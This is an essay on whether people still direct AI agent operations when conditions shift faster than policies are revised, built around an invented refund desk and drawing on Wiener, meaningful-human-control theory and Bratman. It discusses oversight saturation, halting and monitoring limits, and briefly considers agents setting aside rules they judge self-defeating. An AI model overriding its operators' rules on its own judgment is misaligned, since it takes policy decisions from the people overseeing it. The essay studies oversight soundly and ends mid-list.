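# Human direction of AI operations that change faster than their policies are revised

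## Policies, fast operations and the question of who directs them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself. It reads a case, looks up what it needs, decides and acts. Many organisations now run large numbers of agents on one ongoing activity, such as answering customers, screening payments or writing software. People set the general rules but decide few or none of the individual cases. An agent handles a case in seconds, and conditions can change in hours or days. The people who wrote the rules may need weeks to notice the change, agree on new rules and put them into effect, and a legislature may need years. Until then, the agents keep quickly and consistently applying instructions that nobody would give now. Anyone responsible for such an activity has to judge whether people still direct it and, if not, what would restore their direction.

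### Operations, policies and lags

An *operation* is a continuing activity in which AI agents take many decisions or actions under standing instructions. A *policy* is an instruction, set by people, for how the agents should handle a whole class of cases. For example, refusing one customer a refund for worn shoes is a decision under the policy "Give no refund for worn shoes." The *policy-setters* are the people with authority to make, review and change the policy. They are often not the people who maintain the software or answer the telephone, so the person who learns of a problem may have no power to act on it.

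*Policy-level direction* means directing an operation by setting and revising its policies rather than deciding individual cases. Head offices directed their branches this way long before computers. One policy can settle a million cases, too many for managers to decide individually, but it fits only the circumstances its writers had in mind.

Policy-level direction depends on *feedback*, information about the results of past actions that reaches whoever chooses the next ones. A thermostat uses feedback when it measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. A *lag* is the delay between a change and the response to it. A thermostat with a three-hour lag would keep heating a room that was already warm.

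A *shift* is a change in conditions that makes a policy produce results its makers did not intend. The *revision lag* is the time from a shift until a changed policy takes effect. It has three parts. The recognition lag lasts until the policy-setters understand that the shift has happened, the decision lag then lasts until they agree on a changed policy, and the implementation lag lasts from then until the agents act on it.

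### An invented refund desk

Suppose a large online shop hands its refund desk to AI agents. This example is hypothetical and uses round numbers, but companies can already buy similar agents. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers new features that Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, announced for its customer-service agents on 30 November 2026.

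At the invented claims desk, AI agents decide 20,000 claims a day, about fourteen a minute around the clock. They get 1% wrong, or 200 a day, which the people who set the policies know and accept. One policy tells the agents to refuse a claim for a missing parcel when the carrier's record shows a delivery. Then the carrier starts recording parcels as delivered when they reach a neighbourhood pick-up point. Some of these parcels never get further, and the agents now refuse honest claims for them. Wrong decisions rise from 1% to 4%, or 800 a day. A revised policy takes effect 21 days after the carrier's change.

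In those 21 days the agents decide 420,000 claims and get 16,800 of them wrong, where the old rate would have given 4,200. The difference follows from a short formula:

extra wrong decisions = claims per day × rise in the error rate × revision lag in days
= 20,000 × 0.03 × 21 = 12,600

The speed and number of the agents enter through the first factor, the slowness of the people through the last. A desk with twice the volume would do as much extra damage as a desk whose policy-setters took 42 days. (The formula holds for an error rate that jumps once and then stays put. An error that spreads, say because customers copy a trick from one another, does worse.)

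Every agent in this example works properly and follows the written policy, but the policy itself is now wrong. An inspector who checked each decision against it would therefore approve the 600 extra wrong refusals every day.

Some real operations are far larger. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. The report also describes how OpenAI, another AI company, ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments). By the report's rough estimate, one person reading full time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. In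 mathematics, a proof-checking program can confirm the result without anyone reading the rest, but a refund desk has no such checker, because whether a refusal was right depends on what happened to a parcel.

### Halting, correcting and revising

People above an operation can do three different things to it, and the word "control" tends to blur them.

They can *halt* it, which means stopping it without deciding what it should do instead. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice a reason to intervene. At the refund desk, a full halt would prevent 800 wrong decisions a day but also 19,200 right ones, and the policy-setters would still have to work out what to do about missing parcels before they could reopen. *Regulating AI Agents*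 (2026) also warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks (returning a system to an earlier state) might not be effective with AI agents, some of which take consequential actions that nobody can reverse.

People can *correct single outcomes*. For example, a clerk might reopen a refused claim, see that the parcel never arrived and pay the customer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they run and monitoring the system continuously. For irreversible actions, it calls for real-time intervention, with an undo function where technically feasible and prompts for a person to confirm high-impact steps. It also recommends that the software pause only the disputed step and continue with any work that does not depend on it.

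That is sensible for a few weighty actions but impractical for 20,000 small ones. If a clerk needs five minutes per claim, checking every claim takes 208 clerks working eight hours a day, and the shop would have gained little by installing agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace their reviewers. Reviewers come to trust the output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval turn their scrutiny into a reflex, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. This can go unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. Even reviewers who keep their standards see very little of the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50.

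Even a tireless reviewer would leave unchanged the rule that causes the wrong refusals. The clerk pays one customer, and a few minutes later an agent refuses the next one under the same rule. Corrections are also useful as evidence. Policy-setters need to see when a run of reversed refusals all involve one carrier, which requires somebody to collect the reversals and send them up.

Finally, people can *revise the policy*. This is the only one of the three options that changes how the agents treat future missing parcels while the desk stays open. It is also the slowest, and it does nothing for customers already refused. A competent shop would combine all three by suspending refusals for that carrier's parcels, rewriting the rule, and then reopening the old claims.

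The assurance that "a human can always step in" means little unless we know what the human can do and how soon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that the speed and volume of agents' actions exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them. The head of the refund desk could well be answerable for all 12,600 extra errors and able to switch the desk off at any moment, yet have had no say for three weeks in how it handled missing parcels.

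### Wiener's warning

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) set out to refute the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that its operation is therefore always open to human interference and "to a change in policy". Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his book *Cybernetics* had dealt with control and communication in living organisms and machines.

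Wiener argues that, over a limited range of tasks, machines can act far faster than people without being any more intelligent. Even if people could eventually understand any machine they build, they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism changes nothing. To avert a disaster, their understanding would have to develop as fast as the machine performs. Wiener gives the example of a driver who reacts to what the senses report and tries to stop the car, which may by then have hit a wall.

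The one working machine Wiener offers as evidence is a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The program supports a related claim, that learning machines find strategies their makers did not foresee, but it provides little evidence for the argument about delay. Wiener supports that argument with reasoning and everyday examples, the best of which shows that the argument does not require the machine to learn or be original.

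If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt on a huge stock of unsaleable bottles "before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier". Nothing in the factory is clever or has to be especially quick, and the owner could have stopped the line on any day of those six months.

The car and the factory illustrate two separate problems. The car's problem is *fast action*. The driver sees the wall and the brakes work, but the car reaches the wall before the driver can respond. The factory's problem is *late information*. The owner has ample time and power to act but does not know that action is needed. A remedy for one problem would not fix the other. Wiener compares the lack of information to locomotor ataxia, which can disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. The patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand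 up, because the body sends no signals about its position.

Wiener's version of the sorcerer's apprentice falls between the two. In the fable, a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before the master returns. Wiener imagines the boy having to search the master's library for the charm that stops the broom. The boy can see the water rising but does not yet know how to stop it, and it keeps rising while he reads. Policy-setters who have recognised a shift but are still arguing about the new rule are in the same position.

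The refund desk's problem is slightly like the car's but much more like the factory's. The agents act fast, finishing each claim before a person could look at it. But the harm builds up over 21 days, which is enough time for people to do plenty if they know that something is wrong. Agents that worked at a tenth of the speed would have made 1,260 extra errors instead of 12,600, but they would have gone on making them for just as long.

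Wiener advised people using machines too fast to interrupt to be quite sure, before starting them, that the purpose put into them is the one people really desire. This is good advice for a first policy, but it does not protect anyone from a later shift in circumstances. The shop's rule on missing parcels was reasonable when the shop adopted it, but the carrier later changed what "delivered" meant. Wiener described a similar difficulty when he discussed machines that might learn to wage push-button war. He argued that the techniques of such a war would change so much that by the time anyone had gathered enough experience to program the machine, the basis of that experience would be out of date.

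### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish *control* from *oversight*, which helps show where policy-setters fit. Control, in their usage, is operational and happens before or while a system acts. Examples are a limit built into the software and a person who can stop an action under way. Oversight is part of policy and governance, or happens after the event, or both, as with audits, appeals and management reviews. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Some oversight is preventive, but only when someone can use control to act on what it finds. For example, an alarm about a jump in refusals protects customers only if someone can then hold the refusals back.

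Manheim and Homewood admit that the distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where one sets the system's boundary. An automated production line followed by a human quality check can count as one system that includes a person, or as a machine that a person oversees from outside. They insist only that whoever runs the system should state which boundary they chose and understand how the supervision works.

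Directing agents through policy involves both oversight and control. The policy-setters exercise oversight when they meet to review the refund rules. Once the new rule is in the agents' instructions, it works as control, because it limits every later decision in advance. Manheim and Homewood allow for this when they describe changes to a running system as modifications that a governance or oversight decision triggers. During the 21 days, the shop lacks the connection between the two. The old rule still controls the agents effectively, but oversight has not yet produced a rule to replace it.

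Control alone works for fuel injection in cars, which runs too quickly for human supervision, because designers can describe the system and every relevant situation in advance and set strict limits beforehand. Manheim and Homewood hold that designing such limits becomes impossible where the context changes or the scope of action is open. That may be too strong for the shop's refund desk, where a crude cap on refusals per carrier would have caught this particular shift. But someone would have had to think of the cap, and the next shift may not involve a carrier.

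Their paper also explains that human supervision fails for lack of time when harm arrives sooner than a person can understand and react. The refund desk meets that condition for any single claim, but the harm is limited because a wrong refusal is easy to reverse. Banks similarly catch some fraud only after a payment is made, but still in time to reverse it. For an operation whose errors are permanent, a lag of 21 days, or even one, could be too long.

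Whether the shop's managers were directing the desk during those three weeks depends on how strictly direction is defined. They had written the rule, could have halted the agents at any time, and eventually changed the rule. A stricter test might require *tracking*, meaning that the operation responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and *tracing*, meaning that some identifiable person understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

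## Deciding what counts as human direction when the policy is out of date

Tracking and tracing come from a debate about weapons. Many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over machines that select and attack targets on their own, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one that also covers civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person's presence is weak evidence of control. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is part of the process but lacks the information or options to influence it.

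Philosophers of action and planning offer rival tests that give different verdicts on the three weeks at the invented refund desk. Suppose the policy-setters learn on day 12 that the carrier has changed its records, agree on a new rule on day 19 and add it to the agents' instructions on day 21. The desk makes 600 extra wrong refusals a day throughout, so 7,200 of the 12,600 happen before anybody with authority knows about them, and 5,400 happen afterwards.

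### Tracking and tracing

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees a tennis player win what appears to be this year's championship final. Because of rain, the broadcaster is showing last year's final instead, and the same player wins again later that day. The viewer's belief about this year's champion is true and has good grounds, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if the player had lost. Nozick therefore requires that, for a belief to be knowledge, it would change if the fact did, as a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature.

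Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require two such connections. The system's picture of the world has to follow the relevant facts, and its behaviour has to follow the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that the behaviour would change if those reasons changed. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".

For missing parcels, the part about facts comes to a pair of conditions:

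- If the parcel had reached the customer, the agents would treat it as delivered.
- If the parcel had not reached the customer, the agents would not treat it as delivered.

Before the carrier's change, both conditions held, apart from occasional errors. Afterwards, the condition about parcels that never arrived no longer held for those stuck at a pick-up point. The agents had only ever followed the carrier's record, which used to match the parcel's actual location. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with the same defect. It distinguished wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

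On a strict reading, then, the desk failed the test even before the shift, because tracking concerns what would happen if things were different. That reading is too strict to be useful, since every policy relies on some stand-in for the fact that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. But the threshold should apply to each kind of case, not to the whole operation. During the shift the desk still gets 96% of its decisions right overall, but it does poorly on missing parcels from one carrier.

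What people know also matters. A fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much is good enough for a crew that knows about the error, but dangerous for a new crew that hasn't learned of it. Likewise, the carrier's new records would have done no harm if the policy-setters had known how to read them.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two demands. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The head of the refund desk signed the rule, expects complaints and can telephone the carrier, and so could well meet both demands on all 21 days. But suppose the logistics staff know about the pick-up points and never see the refund rules, while the head of the desk never hears from logistics. Then nobody meets both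 demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry about a similar split in armies, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders.

They add a duty that is directly relevant to old policies. People who use a system must check that it still responds to the reasons that now apply to them, and designers must not make this check unduly difficult. They do not say how often anyone should check.

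### How much delay tracking can bear

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into something engineers can design for, using partly automated cars as their example. They start from the traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 division of driving into three levels, each of which constrains the ones below it. Strategic planning covers the choice of destination and route, tactical manoeuvring covers actions such as overtaking, and operational control covers steering and braking.

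As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrase Michon, a system is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to any one of that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The refund desk easily meets this standard, because the policy-setters supply the plan, the agents handle the manoeuvres and operations, and the refusals follow the plan on all 21 days. Wiener's bottle factory would meet it too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find the standard too undemanding, because people could count as in control while "holding very loose reins", with processes they don't really understand or control carrying out their general plans.

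They do not conclude that people should take back the lower levels. A bus passenger carries out a plan to get somewhere without choosing any of the turns, and more automation can increase human control if it makes the system respond better to people's reasons. This refutes the objection that people who set policy but leave individual cases to software cannot be directing it.

Reasons can be arranged on a scale according to how closely they influence behaviour. The closest are simple reasons near in time to the action, such as wanting to steer right. Plans, such as getting home, are further away, and a society's norms and laws are the furthest. A single action can have several of these reasons at once. A driver might steer right to leave the motorway, get home, sleep early and do well at work the next day.

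A person's immediate reasons can also conflict with their more remote ones. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver had meant to leave the steering to the car and to arrive safely. The car responded to the first reason but, at that moment, could not respond to the second, more remote one. The same conflict can arise at the refund desk. The immediate reason there is the written rule, which is to refuse a refund when the record shows a delivery. The more remote reason is the shop's purpose, which is to pay people whose parcels are missing and not people who lie. When a parcel is stuck at a pick-up point, the two conflict, and the agents follow the rule.

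Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a priority rule under which a system acts on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more remote one. That would put the shop's purpose above the wording of its policy. But the agents would first have to notice the conflict, and nothing in the carrier's record shows it. Also, if agents set aside any rule they judged to defeat its own purpose, they would in effect be revising the policy themselves.

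The tracking condition in this paper is that a system can "seamlessly co-vary its behaviour according to certain human patterns of (moral) reasoning". For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a seamless response can still be delayed. They imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds seamlessly, about 14 minutes later, to somebody on Earth who wants to steer away from a crater. They say an absolute delay "will not affect the scale". That is true of the scale, which only puts reasons in order, because adding 14 minutes to all of them doesn't change the order.

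A vehicle moving at five centimetres a second covers 42 metres during a 14-minute delay, so it can avoid a crater 100 metres ahead but will drive into one 30 metres ahead. The operator, the delay and the order of reasons are the same in both cases.

Neither paper specifies how much delay is permitted, but the verdict depends on it. If no delay is permitted, no organisation that works through policies can pass. If a delay of any length is permitted, the bottle factory passes, because its owner eventually finds out. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people and institutions as parts of the system, so the shop's slow revision is a legitimate part of its response. The shop tracks well enough over three months, because it changed its rule after the carrier changed its records, but it does not track well enough in any single week before day 21.

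The Mars vehicle suggests a way to set the figure, which is to measure the distance to the crater. For the refund desk, that distance is the time during which someone can still put a wrong refusal right. Call it the repair time. If the shop can reopen a claim for 60 days, a new rule on day 21 comes soon enough for every customer, provided somebody does reopen the old claims. If the shop can reopen a claim for only 14 days, the refusals from the first week are final before the new rule arrives:

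permanent errors = extra errors per day × (revision lag − repair time)
= 600 × (21 − 14) = 4,200

When the repair time is longer than the lag, no errors become permanent, but the wait for their money still harms the customers. If nobody can undo an action, its repair time is zero and every error made during the lag is permanent.

### Whose reasons, and from when

A desk that responds to "the policy-setters' reasons" might respond to the reasons they had when they wrote the rule, the reasons they have today, or the reasons they would have if they knew what had happened. Until the carrier changed its records, these were all the same.

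Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if the day stays dry she had no normative reason to take it. The policy-setters at the shop believed that the carrier's record showed whether a parcel had arrived, and they wanted to stop false claims. After the shift they still have this motivating reason, but the fact that made the rule a good one no longer holds, even though the rule's wording is unchanged.

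On these assumptions, the three sets of reasons lead to three different verdicts on the missing-parcel claims:

| Reasons that count | Before day 12, when nobody in authority knows | From day 12 to day 21, while the new rule is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Those behind the original rule | The desk follows them | The desk follows them |
| Those the policy-setters hold now | The desk follows them | The desk does not |
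| Those they would hold if informed | The desk does not | The desk does not |

The middle row is absurd as a test of direction. Under it, the policy-setters direct the desk until they find out about a shift, so a shop could improve its score by keeping its managers uninformed. The top row is no better, because no shift could make the desk fail.

Veluwenkamp argues on other grounds for something close to the bottom row. The theory of meaningful human control borrows from theories of personal responsibility, in which addicts act on motivating reasons but lack control because they don't respond to good reasons for stopping. A system under human control should therefore follow the good reasons people have rather than their reasoning, which may be faulty. Veluwenkamp would also use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, so a desk can fail the tracking test while its head remains answerable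 for all 21 days.

But "if informed" needs a limit. Fully informed managers would not want to refuse any honest claim, so even the 1% of errors they knowingly accept would count as a loss of direction. It is fairer to ask what the managers would want, given their existing priorities, if the only new information they had was the carrier's change and its effect on refusals. Otherwise, whoever applies the test can pass off a personal opinion as what the managers "really" wanted.

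*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will lose the money for a child's education. The good reasons are against the trip, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse, because a machine that did only what its owner ought to want would hardly be under the owner's control.

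That paper is mainly about a different difficulty, which is that good reasons often fail to pick out one answer. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but they aren't exactly equal either. The shop's managers face this kind of choice on day 12. They could pay every missing-parcel claim against this carrier and accept some fraud, ask the pick-up point for confirmation and make honest customers wait, or hire clerks to look into each case. Fairness, fraud and waiting time have no common unit. Informed managers would certainly drop the old rule, but being informed doesn't determine what they should replace it with.

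Kozlovski similarly objects that giving each reason on the scale of reasons a value would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. This objection partly fails, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio care only about relative positions. But the scale orders reasons by how close they are to an action, not by how important they are, so it cannot rank stopping fraud against paying honest customers, which are about equally remote from any one refusal.

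One way out is commitment, an idea Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, leaving its application to AI for future research. When reasons leave several options open, a person can commit to one and so gain a reason to favour it. If that is right, even software that perfectly predicted what informed managers would reject could not discover which new rule they wanted, because there is no fact about which one they want until they commit to it. It also follows that an old policy does not always mean that people have stopped directing the operation, since after some changes the policy is still among the options that informed people would find acceptable.

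### The coasting driver

Tracking compares what an operation does with what people want, while another approach looks at what people could do about it. Many philosophers explain an action by its causes, so that a movement is mine if my beliefs and desires produced it. On such a view, the policy-setters direct every refusal because their rule produces it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up causal theories because of problems such as deviant causal chains. In a well-known example, a climber wants to be rid of a companion on the rope, and the thought is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. The desire caused the fall, but the climber did not drop anyone on purpose. Di Nucci prefers to start from control, and uses the idea of guidance from Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978).

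Carter quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car coasts downhill, moved by gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and may never touch the controls. For Frankfurt, the coasting is still the driver's doing, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so "more or less effectively". By contrast, the widening of a pupil when the light fades serves a purpose, but the person does not guide it.

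This fits policy-level direction fairly well. Policy-setters who leave a policy alone because they are content with it are like the coasting driver, and their silence is not evidence that they have lost control. If direction required constant intervention, a desk that ran well enough to need none would count as undirected.

However, the driver's satisfaction with the car's direction means something only because the driver can see where the car is going. If the windscreen showed the road as it was 12 minutes earlier, the driver might be just as content and just as ready to brake, but would be guiding the car along a road it had already left. There would also be a problem if the view were clear but the brakes took nine minutes to work. The words "more or less effectively" have to cover both kinds of delay. They can stay vague in Frankfurt's example because an ordinary driver sees and brakes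 within moments.

The refund desk has both faults, one after the other. Before day 12, its managers are content because they don't know about the wrong refusals. Even if they have the means to intervene, they don't know they need to. From day 12 they can see the problem, and whether they have guidance depends on what they can do about it. If they can only replace the rule, they can't direct the desk for nine days. If they can suspend refusals for this carrier's parcels the same afternoon, they have guidance again on day 12, and the later 5,400 wrong refusals happen because they allow them.

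Under the test based on people's current reasons, human direction ended on day 12. Under Frankfurt's test, it can begin again that day. Frankfurt's verdict is better because managers who know about the problem and could stop it, but let the agents carry on, are still directing the desk, though badly.

People can still direct whatever they are able to prevent or undo, but if they are ready to intervene only after some claims can no longer be corrected, their readiness does not help with those claims.

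### When leaving a policy alone is reasonable

The best defence of an unreviewed policy starts from what policies are for. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, treats a policy as a general intention. Someone who resolves to have only one glass of wine at dinner decides about many dinners at once. Bratman's earlier paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, explains why people would want to do this. Deliberation takes time, and people have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Deciding in advance lets them apply careful thought to moments when they will have no time to think. This works only if they mostly leave their decisions alone, because a person who reopened every plan at each piece of news would get little use out of planning.

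On this view, the managers were still directing the desk on day 10, even without a review. They had decided how to handle missing parcels so that nobody would have to think through thousands of individual cases, and the refusals that day still followed their decision.

According to Bratman, a person must reconsider a plan after learning that it has become impossible, but need not after learning something that merely confirms it. Other news weakens the case for a plan without ruling it out, as when someone arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if it would change the plan and the improvement would outweigh the trouble. Nobody can work this out every time, so people rely on habits of noticing some things and ignoring others. If those habits serve them well enough in the long run, it is reasonable to leave a plan alone out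 of habit, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have been worthwhile.

High volume weakens this defence. Suppose a review of the refund rule costs the shop $10,000 in staff time, and each wrong refusal costs it $20 in lost custom. Six hundred extra refusals cost $12,000 a day, so the review pays for itself within a day. A shift that caused five extra refusals a day would cost $100 a day, and the same review would take 100 days to pay off. Ignoring that one for a while would be sensible. A diner's policy governs one glass an evening, and the effort of rethinking it is large by comparison. A policy that governs thousands of decisions a day spreads the effort so thinly that few shifts are too small to bother with. (Some costs of revision do grow with size, because staff training, published terms and agreements with carriers may all depend on the old rule.)

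The diner and the shop also differ in what they knew. The theatre-goer sees the ticket price, but nothing reached the refund managers before day 12, so they did not decide against thinking again, even by habit. Bratman's argument applies to them if they had set an alarm for unusual refusals, chosen a sensible threshold and been unlucky, since missing the shift was then a risk of a reasonable habit, but not if they had arranged to hear about nothing, since they then had no habit to defend.

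The obvious objection is that people end up bound by past decisions they no longer endorse. On day 15 every manager thinks the rule is wrong, yet the agents keep applying it because of an earlier decision. The people who made that decision may even have left the company. Bratman knows a version of this objection from J. J. C. Smart, who accused some moral philosophers of "rule-worship". These philosophers would keep a promise made to a dying person on a desert island even where breaking it would do more good, although they justify the rule of keeping promises only by the good it does.

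Bratman replies that reasonable stability does not go that far. Once it is obvious to people that a change would be better, even counting the trouble of making it, they must reconsider, unless they have special reason to distrust their own judgement. The later paper adds that an existing policy has only a presumption in its favour, which puts the burden of proof on the challenger but is normally defeated by a clear present judgement. A past decision therefore governs only while the people now in charge let it, and sticking to it against their clear judgement would be what Bratman calls "policy worship".

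The diner seems to be a counterexample, since they do prefer to drink the second glass when deciding whether to have it. Here Bratman appeals to regret. The diner knows that tomorrow they will be sorry if they drink it and glad if they don't, which can make it rational to keep to the policy. The same check works for the shop's manager, who will probably be glad later to have refused to bend a good rule for one furious customer, but will not be glad to have let the agents refuse honest claims until day 21.

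Some philosophers, such as Edward McClennen, would go further. He argues that people can gain from being resolute, that is, from sticking to a plan even when they plainly have nothing more to gain by carrying it out. A shop might say, for example, that its strictness deters false claims only because it never makes exceptions. Bratman rejects resoluteness for people who reflect on their own reasons, but suggests that it may suit an artificial planner, whose designers need only consider how well it does in the long run. The same division suits the refund desk, where the agents can apply the rule without reconsidering it as long as the people above them remain free to reconsider it.

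Bratman leaves open whether the argument extends to the shared policy of a group or institution. Groups also benefit from coordination, but a board whose members come and go does not have one person's continuing life. General benefits may also be too weak a justification. Ferrero, working from Bratman's later writings, holds that conforming to a genuine rational demand over time should matter in each particular instance. The demand should also avoid "bootstrapping", where merely having decided to do something creates a reason to do it. "That was our policy" is therefore a poor answer to a customer with no parcel, because it relies either on the general benefits or on the mere fact that a decision was made.

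Above all, the reply depends on people being able to act when they change their minds. The diner can put the glass down, but the managers change their minds on day 12 and the agents don't change their behaviour until day 21. The objection still holds for those nine days unless the managers can suspend the rule.

### Questions for judging a case

Someone judging a real operation can apply most of what is sound in these tests by asking three questions, each about one kind of case over one period.

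*Did the policy-setters provide for this kind of shift?* They could have done so without predicting pick-up points, by recognizing that a carrier's records might stop meaning what they used to mean and adding an instruction such as "If refusals for one carrier double within a week, stop refusing and call a manager." If such an instruction exists and works, the desk is still carrying out a human decision about the new situation, even if nobody has looked at the instruction for months. A general instruction to treat customers fairly is not enough, because the agents can't tell from it what to do when the record is wrong. The refund rule included neither kind of instruction.

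*Could a change of mind have taken effect before the harm was irreversible?* The relevant time runs from the shift to the first intervention that would have worked, which may come well before the new policy is finished. Refusals could be reversed for only 14 days, so waiting for the new rule made 4,200 of them permanent. If the managers had suspended the old rule and reopened the refused claims on day 12, none would have become final. A judge should ask when the managers last used such a power and how long it took.

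Leaving the policy alone was a choice if someone with authority knew the operation had changed, could have acted, and decided to wait. It can also be a choice in a weaker sense if the managers picked an alarm threshold for good reasons and accepted that smaller changes would not trigger it. A committee that renews forty policies at an annual review without reading them has not made a choice about any of them. Good evidence of a choice would be a dated note of the decision to wait, or a person who can explain the threshold.

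A clear yes to the question about foresight is enough to count the operation as human direction. Without it, the judge needs a yes to both of the other questions, because managers who don't know what is happening are like the sleeping driver even if they could act, and knowing isn't enough if they can't act in time. The shop's managers did not direct its missing-parcel refusals for the first 12 days. After that, if they had the power to suspend the rule, they did direct the refusals, but badly. The shop can easily date its meeting and its new rule, but it may have no record of the day the shift happened, because the shift took place at the carrier.

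## Measuring how fast the operation acts and how slowly its policy is revised

The shop can measure its agents' speed exactly, because the software timestamps every claim. It is harder to measure how long people take to revise the policy, because few organisations log when managers understand a problem. Asking each department how long it takes can also give the wrong total, even if every answer is accurate, because each department times only the part it is responsible for.

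### What to time and where to find it

It is best to time one policy and one kind of case, because an average over the whole operation hides the slow parts. For the rule on missing parcels, the invented refund desk needs seven figures. (The time between shifts and the time to halt are new assumptions.)

| Figure | Record that supplies it | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | The agents' decision log | 20,000 claims |
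| Time between shifts | Past incidents, plus notices from carriers and suppliers | 90 days |
| Repair time | The shop's terms, checked against claims it has actually reopened | 14 days |
| Time to halt | The log of the last real stop or drill | 10 minutes |
| Recognition lag | The carrier's notice for the start, managers' messages or minutes for the end | 12 days |
| Decision lag | The same messages for the start, the dated approval for the end | 7 days |
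| Implementation lag | The approval for the start, the first claims decided under the new rule for the end | 2 days |

The decision log covers only the agents that somebody knows about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, cites a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and the paper advises treating the figure as rough. Staff also have to split the log by kind of case, because the extra wrong refusals make up only 3% of the desk's daily decisions.

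Organisations can easily overestimate the time between shifts because their own files list only the shifts they noticed. A shop can get a better count by asking its carriers and payment firms what they changed last year. If a shift comes every 90 days and each revision takes 21 days, some part of the policy is out of date for 21 ÷ 90, or 23%, of the time. If shifts came every 14 days, each would arrive before the shop had finished revising its policy for the last one, and the agents would hardly ever have fully current rules.

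Repair time runs separately for each action, starting when an agent takes it. The 14 days in the shop's terms are an upper limit, because a customer who needed the shoes for a wedding on Saturday has less time than that.

The worst mistake is to report the time it takes to halt the operation as the time it takes to revise its policy. A manager who says "we can change course in ten minutes" may mean only that the desk can stop in that time, not that a new rule would be ready. The figure may also leave out the time it takes to find someone with the authority to order the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want organisations to give the date of a stop or an independently observed test, or admit that there has been neither.

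Measurements of the recognition lag tend to start too late and end too early. Suppose the first customer complains on day 4, a clerk opens a ticket on day 5, and the head of the desk understands the cause on day 12. The ticket system will show a lag of one day. The true lag is 12 days, though staff may have to work out the starting date afterwards from the refusals.

Most of the decision lag is waiting time. The committee may need only an hour to approve the new refund rule, but if it meets only on Thursdays, the rule can wait a week for that hour. Timing only the meetings would therefore make the organisation appear to decide much faster than it does.

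A new policy is implemented when the agents start applying it, which may be later than the date on the policy document. The agents may not receive the rule until the next software release, and some may keep running on the old instructions after that. Staff can check by putting a test claim through the desk every hour and recording when the answer changes.

### Which part of the lag is worth shortening

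The 12,600 extra wrong decisions divide in proportion to the days:

- recognition: 600 × 12 = 7,200
- decision: 600 × 7 = 4,200
- implementation: 600 × 2 = 1,200

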